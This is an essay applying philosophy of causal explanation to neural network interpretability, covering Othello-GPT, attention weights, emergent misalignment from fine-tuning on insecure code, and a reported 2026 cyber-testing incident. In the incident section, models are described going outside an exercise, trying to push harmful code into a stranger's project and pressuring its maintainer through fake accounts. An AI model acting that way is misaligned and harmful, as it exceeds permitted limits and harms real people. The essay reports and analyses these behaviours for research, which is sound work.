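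The difficulty, as with prompts, is that researchers usually want to know whether the label depends on a property the number represents, such as how favourable the review is, and are rarely interested in the number itself. Millière and Buckner write in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* that one neuron often helps to encode several properties, and that one property is often spread over many neurons. Overwriting one neuron can then change several represented properties and leave part of the intended one in place. If Cammarata is right about neurons, this happens less often than most researchers have thought.

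The new value may also be one the network would never produce. The simplest intervention is ablation, which switches a neuron off, often by setting it to zero. Suppose a neuron's activation is between 3 and 5 for every review anyone has tried. The later layers never received a zero from it during training, and they may produce a strange label simply because their input is strange. Woodward's conditions allow unusual values, so setting the activation to zero is a good intervention on the activation, but it is a poor intervention on favourability because the label may have changed for a reason unrelated to how favourable the review is.

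Millière and Buckner describe a more careful kind of removal, developed by Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues. The researcher trains a linear probe, which uses only a weighted sum of activations, to tell singular nouns from plural ones. The researcher then removes the combination of activations that the probe relies on and leaves the rest intact. A second probe may still find some information about grammatical number, so the researcher repeats this until no linear probe succeeds. If the network then does worse at a task, it was probably using that information.

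Another option is an interchange intervention, which copies values from a run on a different input. Each copied value is then realistic, though the combination may not be. In a 2021 experiment that Millière and Buckner discuss, Belinda Li and colleagues used two texts, each describing how someone emptied a different beaker. They combined activations from both to represent two empty beakers, although no actual text had produced that combination. The combined activations led to continuations consistent with both beakers being empty more often than either text's activations alone did, though not always. If the intervention had merely damaged the network, its output would be unlikely to change so appropriately.

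### The board inside Othello-GPT

Probing involves no intervention. Millière and Buckner compare it to throwing block letters into a pond and working out the word from the ripples. The ripples carry information about the word, but the pond doesn't use that information.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known attempt to go beyond probing, an experiment on a network called Othello-GPT. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The researchers trained a small network of the same type as a language model on 20 million random games, each written as a list of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Its most probable next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent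 of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. When they excluded all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from training, the figure was still only 0.02 per cent, so memorising games can't explain the network's accuracy.

They then tried to read the colour of each square from the activations. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20 per cent of squares, but a probe that was a small neural network was wrong on only 1.7 per cent at the best layer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, raises the worry that such a flexible probe might itself compute the board from the list of moves. The same kind of probe had an error rate of about 26 per cent on an untrained network, which makes this less likely. But even if Othello-GPT computes the board, it might not use it to predict moves.

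To test this, Li and colleagues changed the board that the probe read from the activations. To change a square from white to black, for example, they adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe read the square as black, then let the network finish its calculation. If the altered board allowed ten legal moves, they took the network's ten most probable moves and counted how many were illegal and how many legal moves were missing. These errors averaged 0.12 per position over 1,000 positions. Without the edit, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors when judged by the altered board.

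They repeated the test on 1,000 boards that no legal game could reach, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is strong evidence that the edits did more than disturb the network with unfamiliar activations. Disturbance alone might make the network predict illegal moves, but there is no reason to expect it to produce the moves that are legal on a given impossible board.

Li and colleagues got the best results when they edited several consecutive layers. If they changed only one, later layers could still draw on unedited activations from earlier moves. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) points out that editing a single layer had some effect, and suggests that the network builds its representation of the board gradually across layers. Researchers may therefore be able to read the board from one layer but need to edit several to change it. A small effect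 from editing one layer doesn't show that the network doesn't use the board representation.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, revised the description of what the network represents. They trained linear probes to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. These probes were 99.6 per cent accurate, compared with about 75 per cent for linear probes that classified squares as black, white or empty. The earlier probes had failed because the two players' colours swap roles after every move. The new categories also made the intervention simpler. Adding a fixed set of numbers to the activations turned one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, with an average of 0.10 errors.

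Nanda and colleagues also found that the network's internal representation of the board only partly explains its moves. From about the middle of a game, the network often computed the right moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that it uses simpler methods once few squares are empty. Editing the board representation still changed the network's moves in late positions, with an average of only about 0.11 errors, so it seems to use several methods at once.

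Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, made probe scores easier to interpret by asking how well someone could guess the board without working out which discs had changed colour. Simple facts about the moves, such as who placed each disc, gave 80 per cent accuracy. The old linear probe reached only 74 per cent, so its score was no evidence that the network keeps track of captured discs. When discs were labelled "mine" and "yours", the simple facts gave 81 per cent and the linear probe reached 99 per cent.

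Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that all of them represented the board in similar ways. But the results depend on the training games. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, describe work by Keyon Vafa and colleagues on a version trained on real championship games. This network could predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same board, so its predictions did not depend only on the board.

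Cao and colleagues also found that the original network, trained on random games, assigns illegal moves a total probability of up to 7.1 per cent late in a game, although its top choice is nearly always legal. They trained probes that distinguish legal from illegal moves, and they leave to future work whether changing the activations these probes use would make the network play illegal moves.

### Do attention weights explain outputs?

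An attention layer combines information from different positions in a text. Each position gets an attention weight, and the weights add up to 1. Many researchers have highlighted the words with the largest weights in colour as a possible explanation of the output.

*Why Attention is Not Explanation* (Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten, 2020) reviews the dispute that followed. In 2019 Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace showed that scrambling a trained network's attention weights, or replacing them with very different ones, often left the output the same. Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith found that they could set a large share of the weights to zero, in some cases over 90 per cent, without changing the network's decision. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that some of the tasks were so easy that attention made no difference to the results. They also objected to changing the weights while keeping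 the rest of the network fixed. When they trained the attention weights together with the other layers, they could change the weights much less without changing the output.

Scrambling the weights can leave the result unchanged. Suppose three positions have scores of 3, −1 and −2 for how favourable the review is, and weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The weighted sum is 2.1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.7. Swapping the first and last weights gives 0.3 − 0.2 − 1.4 = −1.3, which could well reverse the label. But earlier layers may already have mixed the words together, so that every position has a score of 1.7. The sum is then 1.7 however the weights are scrambled, and a large weight on the position of "superb" doesn't mean that "superb" mattered more than other words.

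Grimsley and colleagues agree that attention weights don't explain outputs, but for a different reason. They argue that the experiments were not "surgical" interventions, because the attention layer depends on complex calculations in earlier layers and researchers can't hold every relevant variable fixed. They conclude that attention can't provide causal explanations, and they recommend non-causal explanations for deep networks.

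This argument seems to confuse causes with direct causes. Grimsley and colleagues say that one variable can't explain another if it acts only through variables that would have to stay fixed, but Woodward's third condition allows those variables to change. The earlier layers don't prevent an intervention either, because the attention weights stopped depending on them when Jain and Wallace overwrote the weights, as the second condition requires. Wiegreffe and Pinter's retraining failed as an intervention on the weights because it changed the rest of the network too. Its results concern the effect of training, which is a structuring cause of the output.

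The experiments are still weaker evidence against attention than they first appear. Jain and Wallace searched for changes that don't affect the output, but X explains Y if *some* change to X would change Y. Someone could replace "superb" with "excellent", get the same label, and wrongly conclude that the adjective doesn't matter. The experiments do establish that the size of an attention weight is a poor guide to how much the output depends on it. To measure that dependence, a researcher has to change the weight in several ways, or change the word.

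### Following a suggestion from the prompt to the answer

Researchers can combine interventions on the prompt with interventions on the activations. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) gave two language models, Gemma-4-E4B-it and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, stories in which people describe a moral conflict and asked whether the author was in the wrong. Half of the prompts included the sentence "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think." With this sentence, Gemma's agreement with the verdicts of an online community fell from 76.2 to 72.6 per cent, and DeepSeek's from 72.3 to 62.5. A search of 500 replies from each model found that the written reasoning mentioned the suggestion in only 4 of Gemma's replies and 113 of DeepSeek's.

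A model's replies to the two prompts differ in wording from the first sentence on, which makes their activations hard to compare. Im and colleagues therefore ran the same reply through the model once after each prompt and compared the next-token probabilities at every point. This separates the suggestion's effect on each token from any effect it has by changing earlier words in the reply.

Next they trained a small network to adjust the model's activations at a middle layer so that the probabilities after one prompt matched those after the other. They removed individual adjustments to find the important ones. Many of these were at the question itself or at places with little meaning of their own, such as line breaks, indents and punctuation.

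An added network could create activations that the model would never produce, so Im and colleagues tested these places again without it. They copied the model's own activations at the question and at these "filler" tokens from one run into the other. This removed 16.2 per cent of the difference between the two sets of probabilities for Gemma and 19.3 per cent for DeepSeek. Copying activations at the same number of random places always removed less of it. In one example, Gemma became more likely to say that an apology left the author feeling guilty rather than suspicious.

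The suggestion therefore acts partly through tokens that a person reading the reply would skip. But more than 80 per cent of its effect remains unexplained, and Im and colleagues studied only one kind of suggestion. Their comparison prompt left the suggestion out, so some of the effect could come from adding any sentence at that point. A neutral sentence of the same length would have been a better comparison.

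### Is a network a causal system?

These experiments all assume that a network has causes and effects in it. Stefan Buijsman, in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, denies this. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A trained model is a mathematical function, and the software that computes it is an abstract specification that many computers could run.
2. Abstract objects don't cause anything.
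3. When we explain a model's output, we want to explain the model and not a particular computer.
4. So the explanation is mathematical and not causal.

Buijsman finds that changes to a model's inputs or internal values can meet all four of Woodward's conditions for an intervention if we replace "causes" with a non-causal kind of dependence. In this kind of dependence, a different input would have given a different output, just as 7 + 6 would have given a different sum if the 6 had been an 8.

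Without causes, though, it is hard to say why a model's inputs explain its outputs and not the reverse. If two numbers are added, either one can be worked out from the total and the other number. Programs that produce counterfactual instances also work backwards when they start from the desired decision and search for the smallest change to the application that would lead to it. Yet the bank's refusal doesn't explain Mr Jones's income. Buijsman answers that any computer running the model has to carry out the earlier steps before the later ones, and that explanations follow this order.

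This answer relies on the physical process that Buijsman wanted to set aside and that Erasmus and colleagues treat as causal. Premise 3 is the weak point in his argument. Someone who asks why the chatbot answered "positive" this morning is asking about an event, but a function doesn't occur at any particular time. Two chips that round differently can produce different labels, and a faulty memory chip can also change an answer. The function on paper is the same in each case, so it can't explain the difference.

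Buijsman is right that we can also ask about the function, for instance why it returns "positive" for this review on any computer that works properly. As long as the computer has no faults, researchers who change prompts and activations can answer both questions with the same experiments, so they rarely need to choose between the questions.

His best examples are limits that apply to every model. Suppose that, in each of two groups, a medical test finds 80 per cent of the people who have a disease and wrongly flags 10 per cent of those who don't. If half of one group has the disease, the test flags 0.8 × 50 + 0.1 × 50 = 45 per cent of that group. If a fifth of the other group has it, the test flags 0.8 × 20 + 0.1 × 80 = 24 per cent. A developer may want the groups to have equal accuracy for sick people, equal accuracy for healthy people and equal shares flagged, but no change to the weights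 can achieve all three unless the test becomes useless, flagging healthy people as often as sick ones. An intervention that made the disease equally common in both groups would remove the conflict, so the difference between the groups helps to explain it in Woodward's sense. But the explanation also depends on the arithmetic, which no intervention can change.

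## How widely an explanation must hold

The bank gave Mr Jones a minimal explanation in Woodward's sense, but people usually want more, such as knowing what would happen at other incomes or to other applicants. Philosophers therefore also compare generalisations by their invariance, which is how well they hold when circumstances change.

### Invariance and stability

Suppose a spring stretches by 2 centimetres for every 100 grams hung from it. The rule holds up to about a kilogram, but anything heavier bends the metal out of shape. The rule is therefore invariant under only some changes to the weight, which is the explaining variable. It may also fail once the spring has rusted, even for light weights. Rust is a background condition because it doesn't appear in the rule. Philosophers call a rule stable if it holds across many background conditions.

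A rule can hold for every value of its variable and still not be very stable. Suppose the bank considers whether an applicant has an MBA as well as their income. Someone who has studied only applicants without the degree may conclude that the bank approves exactly those who earn at least $35,000. That rule is right at every income for applicants like Mr Jones, but wrong about some who have an MBA. Adding the MBA to the rule fixes this by turning a background condition into a variable.

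If the chatbot's label seems to depend on whether a review calls the acting "superb" or "dull", a researcher can test invariance by trying other adjectives, such as "fine" or "wooden". She can test stability by keeping "superb" and "dull" and changing something else, such as the rest of the review, the developer's instructions or the model version.

### What makes one explanation deeper than another

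Christopher Hitchcock and Woodward argued in 2003 that one explanation is deeper than another if its generalisation answers more what-if-things-had-been-different questions. Buijsman (2022) applies their account to AI in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI* and points out a difficulty with simply choosing the most general rule. A table that lists every possible input to a model with its output is never wrong about that model, but Buijsman thinks it would be a poor explanation because it lacks abstract variables and doesn't apply to any other model.

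Buijsman illustrates abstraction with an example from Woodward, in which a pigeon has learned to peck at anything red. If it pecks at a scarlet card, "because the card was red" is a better explanation than "because the card was scarlet", since it also applies to crimson cards. He adopts Thomas Blanchard's definition, under which "red" is more abstract because every scarlet card is red but not every red card is scarlet.

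An explanation can be too abstract. Laura Franklin-Hall imagined someone explaining the peck by saying that the pigeon met something stimulating, where "stimulating" covers red things, food, a tickle on the chin and an electrical signal to the brain. This is more abstract than "red" and covers every peck, but it is a worse explanation. Buijsman, again following Blanchard, replies that an explanation should also be specific, meaning that it leaves out possibilities that make no difference to the case. Food makes no difference here, because as long as the card is red, the pigeon pecks with or without it.

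Buijsman also prefers generalisations with a broader scope, which he measures by the number of models they apply to. One image classifier identified tench, a kind of fish, by the presence of human fingers. Anglers like to hold tench up for the camera, so fingers and tench appeared together so often in the training photographs that using the fingers was the easiest way to get more answers right. A similar explanation applies to a recruitment system that rejects women who apply for engineering jobs.

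The last requirement is accuracy, which Buijsman suggests measuring across a whole set of models and inputs:

error = average of (G(b, X) − b(X))²

Here b(X) is the output that model b gives for input X, and G(b, X) is the output it should give according to the generalisation.

It isn't obvious why an explanation of one model's output is better if it also holds for other models. If a user asks why a chatbot answered "positive" about a review, whether the same rule holds for a competitor's chatbot has no effect on that answer. Buijsman replies that changing the training data produces, strictly, a different model, so anyone who asks how the data affected an output is already comparing models. This is a good reason to value breadth when the question is about training, but a weaker one when it is about the words in a review.

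### Twenty adjectives

Abstraction, breadth and accuracy can favour different explanations. Suppose a small classifier labels reviews of the form "The film was ___", where the missing word is one of ten adjectives of praise or ten of criticism. It gets every review right except the one with "terrific", which it labels "negative", perhaps because the word starts like "terrible".

Someone could explain its labels with a praise rule, which gives "positive" to praise and "negative" to criticism. This rule correctly predicts the labels of 19 of the 20 adjectives. They could instead use a list rule, which gives "positive" to nine listed adjectives and "negative" to everything else. The list rule correctly predicts all 20 labels but is less abstract.

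If we add nine more classifiers, each of which mislabels a different adjective of praise, the praise rule is right about 19 adjectives for every classifier, or 190 cases out of 200. The list rule is right about all 20 for the first classifier, but for each of the others it is wrong about both "terrific" and the adjective that classifier mislabels. Its total is 20 + 9 × 18 = 182, so it is less accurate than the praise rule across all ten classifiers, even though it is more accurate for the first.

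Buijsman allows that a small decision tree may explain more than a larger and slightly more accurate one, but he doesn't say how much accuracy is worth giving up. In this example, the answer depends on which output needs explaining. The praise rule is probably the better explanation for a review that says "superb", but it gives the wrong label for one that says "terrific". In that case it doesn't even meet Woodward's minimal definition, however well it does on other reviews.

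### Training models on insecure code

The same questions arise when researchers intervene on training instead of on a prompt. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues further trained language models on requests for code paired with replies that contained security holes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) reports that the models then gave harmful and toxic replies to questions unrelated to code. When one user asked what the model would wish for, the reply was about killing people who were dangerous to it. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

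Betley and colleagues tested whether the insecure code alone made the models broadly harmful. They trained other models on the same insecure replies, but changed the requests to give the user a legitimate reason for wanting such code, such as testing a security scanner. These models did not become broadly harmful, and neither did models given extra training on secure code.

The comparison rules out any explanation based only on what the two insecure sets share, such as the identical content and length of their replies. It also rules out the idea that any further training wears away a model's earlier safety training, because the comparison models had further training too. The effect seems to depend on the combination of insecure code and a user who stated no reason for wanting it.

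The control doesn't show what happened inside the models. Giordani thinks that training on insecure code erodes earlier safety training and lets older behaviour return. He compared three versions of a Qwen model. The version trained on insecure code gave the harmful wish a probability close to that given by the original model, before any safety training, while the safety-trained version gave it a much lower one. He also calculated how each training example would change the weights. Examples with and without a legitimate purpose often called for unrelated or even opposite changes, although the replies were the same. This fits his theory, but it also fits the rival theory that the training strengthens something like a malicious character, and Giordani doesn't claim to have proved his account.

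In later experiments, Edward Turner and colleagues produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports, according to *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026). The effect is therefore invariant under some large changes to the subject of the training data.

It is less stable across the questions people later ask the model. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested 12 combinations of models and harmful training data on 822 questions, mostly unrelated to the training. They measured how far the original model's activations for each question were from its average activations for the training questions. After training, closer questions tended to draw more harmful replies. The average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect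 relationship, compared with −0.07 before training. Harmfulness is probably harder to predict for single questions than this suggests, because the researchers averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions.

The format of the training data also matters. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice without changing the content. For instance, they turned a reply expressing a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos into a function that returns the same sentence. Training on such unpopular tastes can also cause emergent misalignment. Changing the format reduced the rate of misaligned replies by an average of 52.5 per cent. "Training on harmful content causes broad misalignment" is therefore a useful generalisation, but it leaves out format, which accounts for about half of the effect in these experiments.

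An explanation based on activations held less widely than it first seemed. Earlier work had found that models trained on different harmful data share almost the same "misalignment direction", a pattern of activations that researchers can add or remove to make replies more or less harmful. Li and colleagues confirmed this for medical and financial advice, where the similarity between directions averaged 0.77 in one model on a scale from −1 to 1, but between medical advice and insecure code it was −0.04. When they removed the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice, its replies became more harmful.

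Other apparent findings came from poor interventions. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment by training a Qwen model on risky financial advice. About 40 examples of safe advice then seemed to cure it, and another round of risky advice did not bring the harmful replies back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, so switching between them changed both the kind of advice and its length. After the researchers made the lengths similar, risky advice could misalign the model again.

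### Why a model did not stop

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had to explain a serious incident in one of its own tests. In July 2026 it asked several models to find protected data on a simulated network, with internet access on and some safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes models acting against real people or organisations outside the exercise in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of these were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

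In some runs, an error in the instructions implied that the task had no permitted solution. This may have made Mythos 5 more likely to go outside the exercise, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Mythos 5 also did so in some runs with correct instructions.

Another possibility was that the model carried on because it lacked evidence that the maintainer was real. Its notes called the people involved "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident. During long tasks, a summary periodically replaces the model's record of its work. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 was about to submit the code and replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer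 was an unrelated outsider or that the internet connection was real. The model continued from there in a simulation without internet access, 25 times for each even number of clarifications from 0 to 16.

The clarifications did not change what Mythos 5 did. With all 16 in place, it continued in all 25 runs. If they had reduced its chance of continuing even to 85 per cent, it would have continued in all 25 less than 2 per cent of the time. But the clarifications changed its answers when the researchers stopped the task and asked about the maintainer. With about four in place, it answered more than half the time that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the exercise.

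A null result like this helps to explain the behaviour because it rules out a possible reason for it. If missing information had been the reason, supplying it should have made the model stop. The result also makes another generalisation more stable, since "At this point in this task, Mythos 5 carries on" now holds across a wide range of information about the target. Giving the model better information is therefore unlikely to be enough to prevent the behaviour.

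A null result covers only the changes that someone tried. Järviniemi and colleagues also added a separate section to the summary that explicitly told the model not to attack, and it then continued the attack in only 3 of 25 runs. They are right to find those three runs concerning, but the fall from 25 to 3 matters more for explaining the behaviour. The prohibition apparently had a large effect, although factual clarifications had none. However, the new section also repeated that the maintainer was real, and it did so under a prominent heading, while the clarifications were scattered through a long summary. Testing a section with an equally prominent heading and only the facts would show how much of the effect came from the prohibition.

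The model's statements about the maintainer may partly result from its continuing with the task. In the runs with all 16 clarifications, the researchers repeated their questions after every step, and Mythos 5 answered more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. New evidence doesn't seem to explain this change, since another model reviewed what Mythos 5 had found during these runs and judged that in 18 of the 25 it suggested the maintainer was real. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest "motivated reasoning", which ascribes a goal to the model, though they admit that their evidence about the cause is indirect.

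To find out how broad the behaviour was, they also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, while none of the other six did so in more than 8 per cent. The behaviour clearly depends on the model, but models differ in too many ways for this comparison to show why. For instance, Anthropic's newer models had much lower rates than Mythos 5, but they also recognised more often that the exercise was a test of their alignment, and they might behave worse when they don't.

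### Small changes of wording

Language models often respond differently to prompts that mean the same thing. A paper listed in UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* found that how a user phrases their input affects how sycophantic a model is. Järviniemi and colleagues found the same problem with their own questions. In their main comparison, six of the seven models often carried on in situations where they answered that a real person would be harmed. When the researchers instead asked whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

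Invariance comes in degrees, and Woodward's definition requires a generalisation to survive only some changes. A generalisation about a language model can therefore explain its behaviour even if someone can always find a rewording that breaks it. The rule about weights fails for heavy loads and rusty springs, yet it still explains why a sound spring with 200 grams on it has stretched by 4 centimetres. A critic who rejected every generalisation that some rewording can break would have to reject the spring rule too.

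Researchers can measure how widely an explanation holds. Suppose someone rewrites a review in 100 ways that keep its meaning, and swapping "superb" for "dull" changes the label in 92 of them. The adjective helps explain the label in those 92 versions, and anyone who relies on the explanation knows roughly how often it will fail. If the swap changed the label in only 3 versions, the adjective would still help explain those 3 labels, but something else about their wording would matter too, and a good explanation would have to include it.

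Wording can also change how likely an answer is without changing what the answer depends on. Suppose the chance of "positive" is 70 per cent with "superb" and 20 per cent with "dull", and an extra comma lowers these figures to 60 and 10. The adjective still makes a difference of 50 percentage points, with or without the comma. Someone who looked only at the chatbot's replies might see the label change after the comma is added and wrongly conclude that the adjective doesn't matter.

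The effects of wording can themselves be regular. Li and colleagues paraphrased their questions and added random tokens, which changed how harmful the replies were. Neither the distance from the training data nor the shared misalignment direction predicted these changes. They predicted them better with a direction fitted separately for each set of training data, using the harmfulness of the trained model's replies to other questions. Wording can then become one more variable in the generalisation, as the MBA did in the bank's rule.

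The objection is much stronger against explanations that researchers have tested on only one prompt. If swapping "superb" for "dull" changes a review's label, the swap explains the label on that review, but it provides no evidence that the adjective would matter if the reviewer had phrased the rest differently.

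## Explaining a network by a simpler causal model

Swapping "superb" for "dull" can show that the chatbot's label depends on the adjective. The label also depends on how favourable the review is, on thousands of activations and on voltages in a chip. Changing any of these can change the label, so each meets Woodward's minimal requirement. We need a further criterion to decide which of them belong in a good explanation.

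### Red, scarlet and coloured

The pigeon that pecks at red cards first appeared in a 1992 paper by the philosopher Stephen Yablo, who called her Sophie. Yablo thought a cause should be proportional to its effect, neither too narrow nor too broad. When Sophie pecks at a scarlet card, the card's redness is proportional to the peck. Yablo went further and said the scarlet colour did not cause the peck at all.

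That seems too strict. In The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021), Woodward discusses an objection by Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober. Suppose a rule gives Y the value 6 when X is 3 and also when X is 22. If X is 3, this surely caused Y to be 6, even though 22 would have given the same result. Neural networks contain many such rules. A neuron that turns negative numbers into zero outputs zero whether its sum is −2 or −5, and it would be odd to deny that a sum of −2 made it output zero.

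Woodward therefore treats proportionality as a matter of degree. "Sophie pecked because the card was coloured" is false, because it implies that she would peck at a card of any colour. "Sophie pecked because the card was scarlet" is true but omits that she would also peck at other shades of red. The more such facts a causal claim omits, the less proportional it is. Similarly, "because the review contained the word 'superb'" may be a true explanation of the chatbot's label, but "because the review contained strong praise" is more proportional, because it also covers words such as "excellent" that would have had the same effect.

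Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, objected that interventionism still can't pick the right level of explanation, because its standards favour explanations that are either too detailed or so abstract that they are almost empty. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, responded by revising his account of proportionality and adding the idea of conditional irrelevance, which also helps with the older worry that higher-level causes such as praise may not do anything.

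### Kim's worry that higher-level causes are redundant

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim raised this worry about the mind. Pain is probably a different physical state in a human and in an octopus, so philosophers who aren't dualists often treat it as a higher-level property that various physical states can realise. But whenever someone is in pain, the brain state that realises the pain is already enough to make them wince. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation*, it is then hard to see what the pain itself contributes as a cause. *Kim on Causal Exclusion* quotes Kim's claim that a sufficient cause "appears to exclude other independent purported causes".

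We can apply Kim's reasoning to the chatbot:

1. On any run, the network's representing the review as favourable consists in its having certain activations.
2. Those activations and the weights are enough to produce the label.
3. An event rarely has two independent causes that are each enough to produce it.
4. So representing the review as favourable contributes nothing to the label beyond what the activations contribute.

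Premise 3 is plausible for independent causes, such as two assassins who happen to fire at the same moment. But the network's representation of the review is not independent of the activations that make it up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who steps on someone's toe. Both the man and his foot cause the pain, and nobody thinks that one cause excludes the other.

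If the argument worked, it would also rule out explaining a label by citing activations. It applies to anything that different physical states can realise, and different chips can store the same activation as different voltages. Some philosophers accept this kind of consequence and say that we need to explain how any higher-level property, including those of biology and geology, could be a cause. For a researcher who studies networks, the consequence is a good reason to doubt the argument.

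Kim described the notion of causation behind his argument as perfectly intuitive. *Experiments on Causal Exclusion* reports three experiments that found little support for this. Laypeople were willing to count both a higher-level property and the states that realise it as causes, and saw no problem with an effect having both. This makes it harder for Kim to rely on intuition, though it doesn't refute him.

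One fact can depend on another without being caused by it. *Distributional Counterfactual Dependence in the Special Sciences* (Zhang, 2026) illustrates this with Kim's example of Socrates and his wife Xanthippe. If Socrates had not died, Xanthippe would not have become a widow. Yet no causal process led from his death to her widowhood. Her becoming a widow follows from his death, given that they were married.

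In *Downward Causation and Levels*, Woodward requires that someone could in principle set a cause and its effect to any combination of their values. Saying hello loudly can't cause saying hello, because nobody can say hello loudly without saying hello. Likewise, Socrates's death can't cause Xanthippe's widowhood, because nobody could make her his widow while keeping him alive. The network's representation of the review and the label it outputs pass this test, because a differently trained network could represent a review as favourable and still label it "negative". The representation and the activations that make it up fail the test, so neither causes the other.

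### When lower-level detail stops mattering

Woodward's main reply to worries like Kim's uses conditional irrelevance. Let L be a large set of detailed variables, U a much smaller set of higher-level variables and E the explanandum. L is irrelevant to E, conditional on U, if three things are true:

1. Some interventions on L change E.
2. Some interventions on U change E.
3. Once an intervention has fixed U, no further change to L that is consistent with U's value changes E.

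Woodward gives the example of a gas, whose molecules would take more than 10²⁴ numbers to describe fully. If the temperature stays the same, rearranging the molecules makes practically no difference to the pressure, so an explanation of the pressure can mention the temperature and ignore the molecules. The details an explanation can ignore depend on what is being explained. Explaining how much heat it takes to warm the gas requires quantum mechanics, however much we know about its temperature and pressure.

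Some higher-level variables fail the third condition. For example, the number of adjectives in a review is a poor variable for explaining the chatbot's labels. Adding "superb" and adding "dull" both raise this number by one but have opposite effects on the label, so raising the number has no definite effect. The network's representation of how favourable the review is would be a better variable, provided that all activation patterns that represent the same degree of favourability lead to the same label. Finding out whether they do requires experiments on the network.

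Woodward claims only that we may use U when this condition holds, because we lose nothing by doing so, and not that an explanation in terms of L would be worse. He thinks we usually choose U because we can't measure or calculate with L, but that U is enough because of facts about nature, not about us. This seems the right answer to Kim. It gives higher-level variables no extra causal powers, but it explains how someone who ignores the activations can still say correctly what the label depends on.

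Complete irrelevance is rare, and Woodward also allows for cases in which U accounts for most of the variation in E. *Autonomy generalised* develops the idea for cases in which only some of the details still matter. For example, a chatbot's label for a review might depend on how favourable the review is and on one neuron that responds to exclamation marks. An explanation could then mention both and ignore all other activations.

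### What it would take to replace an explanation

Zhang's own answer to Kim concerns explanations of probability distributions, such as error rates. The chatbot's 70 per cent chance of saying "positive" is part of such a distribution. Zhang argues that a higher-level explanation is redundant only if a lower-level one could replace it without loss. The replacement would have to explain the same contrast and the same feature of the distribution, in the same range of circumstances and at the same level of detail. Researchers would also need evidence for the replacement other than the distribution it is supposed to explain.

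Zhang imagines an experiment in which people make choices while doing a distracting task, and the effect to be explained is that they make more slow errors when the distracting task is harder. In one neural model, a signal either gets through and produces a fast, correct response, or fails and leads to a slow guess that is right half the time. For easy choices, the signal fails 20 per cent of the time with the easier distraction and 40 per cent with the harder one. Half of the resulting guesses are wrong, so slow errors rise from 10 to 20 per cent. For difficult choices, the same calculation gives a rise from 20 to 30 per cent. This model could replace the psychological explanation, as long as there is separate evidence for its probabilities.

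A different neural model gives the same total numbers of errors and fast responses. But all its errors are fast, and people use slow responses to correct mistakes, so it predicts no slow errors, however hard the distracting task is. Someone who checked only the two totals would think the model worked, although it can't explain the increase in slow errors.

Zhang's standard lets researchers investigate redundancy case by case, which is better than arguing about it in general. Zhang also concedes a good deal to Kim, since by this standard a good enough neural model would make the psychological explanation unnecessary. Anyone who has a network's weights can calculate how its probabilities would change for any input. But a record of activations from past runs would not replace the explanation "more favourable reviews are more likely to get the label 'positive'", because it does not show what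 would happen with other reviews.

### A network that compares two pairs

Researchers who propose a higher-level explanation of a network need a way to check that it is true of the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use causal models to make this check precise. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a function that calculates its value from the values of other variables. To intervene on a variable, we replace its function with a fixed value and recalculate everything that depends on it. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are its inputs and activations, and a simple algorithm can also be a causal model.

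Their example comes from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike in one respect, namely that the objects in both pairs are the same or the objects in both pairs are different. Humans and chimpanzees can learn this task, but pigeons have not succeeded at it. We can write the objects as 0s and 1s, with x₁ and x₂ as the left pair and x₃ and x₄ as the right pair. A simple algorithm for the task has three steps:

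B₁ = 1 if x₁ = x₂, and 0 otherwise

B₂ = 1 if x₃ = x₄, and 0 otherwise

C = 1 ("yes") if B₁ = B₂, and 0 ("no") otherwise

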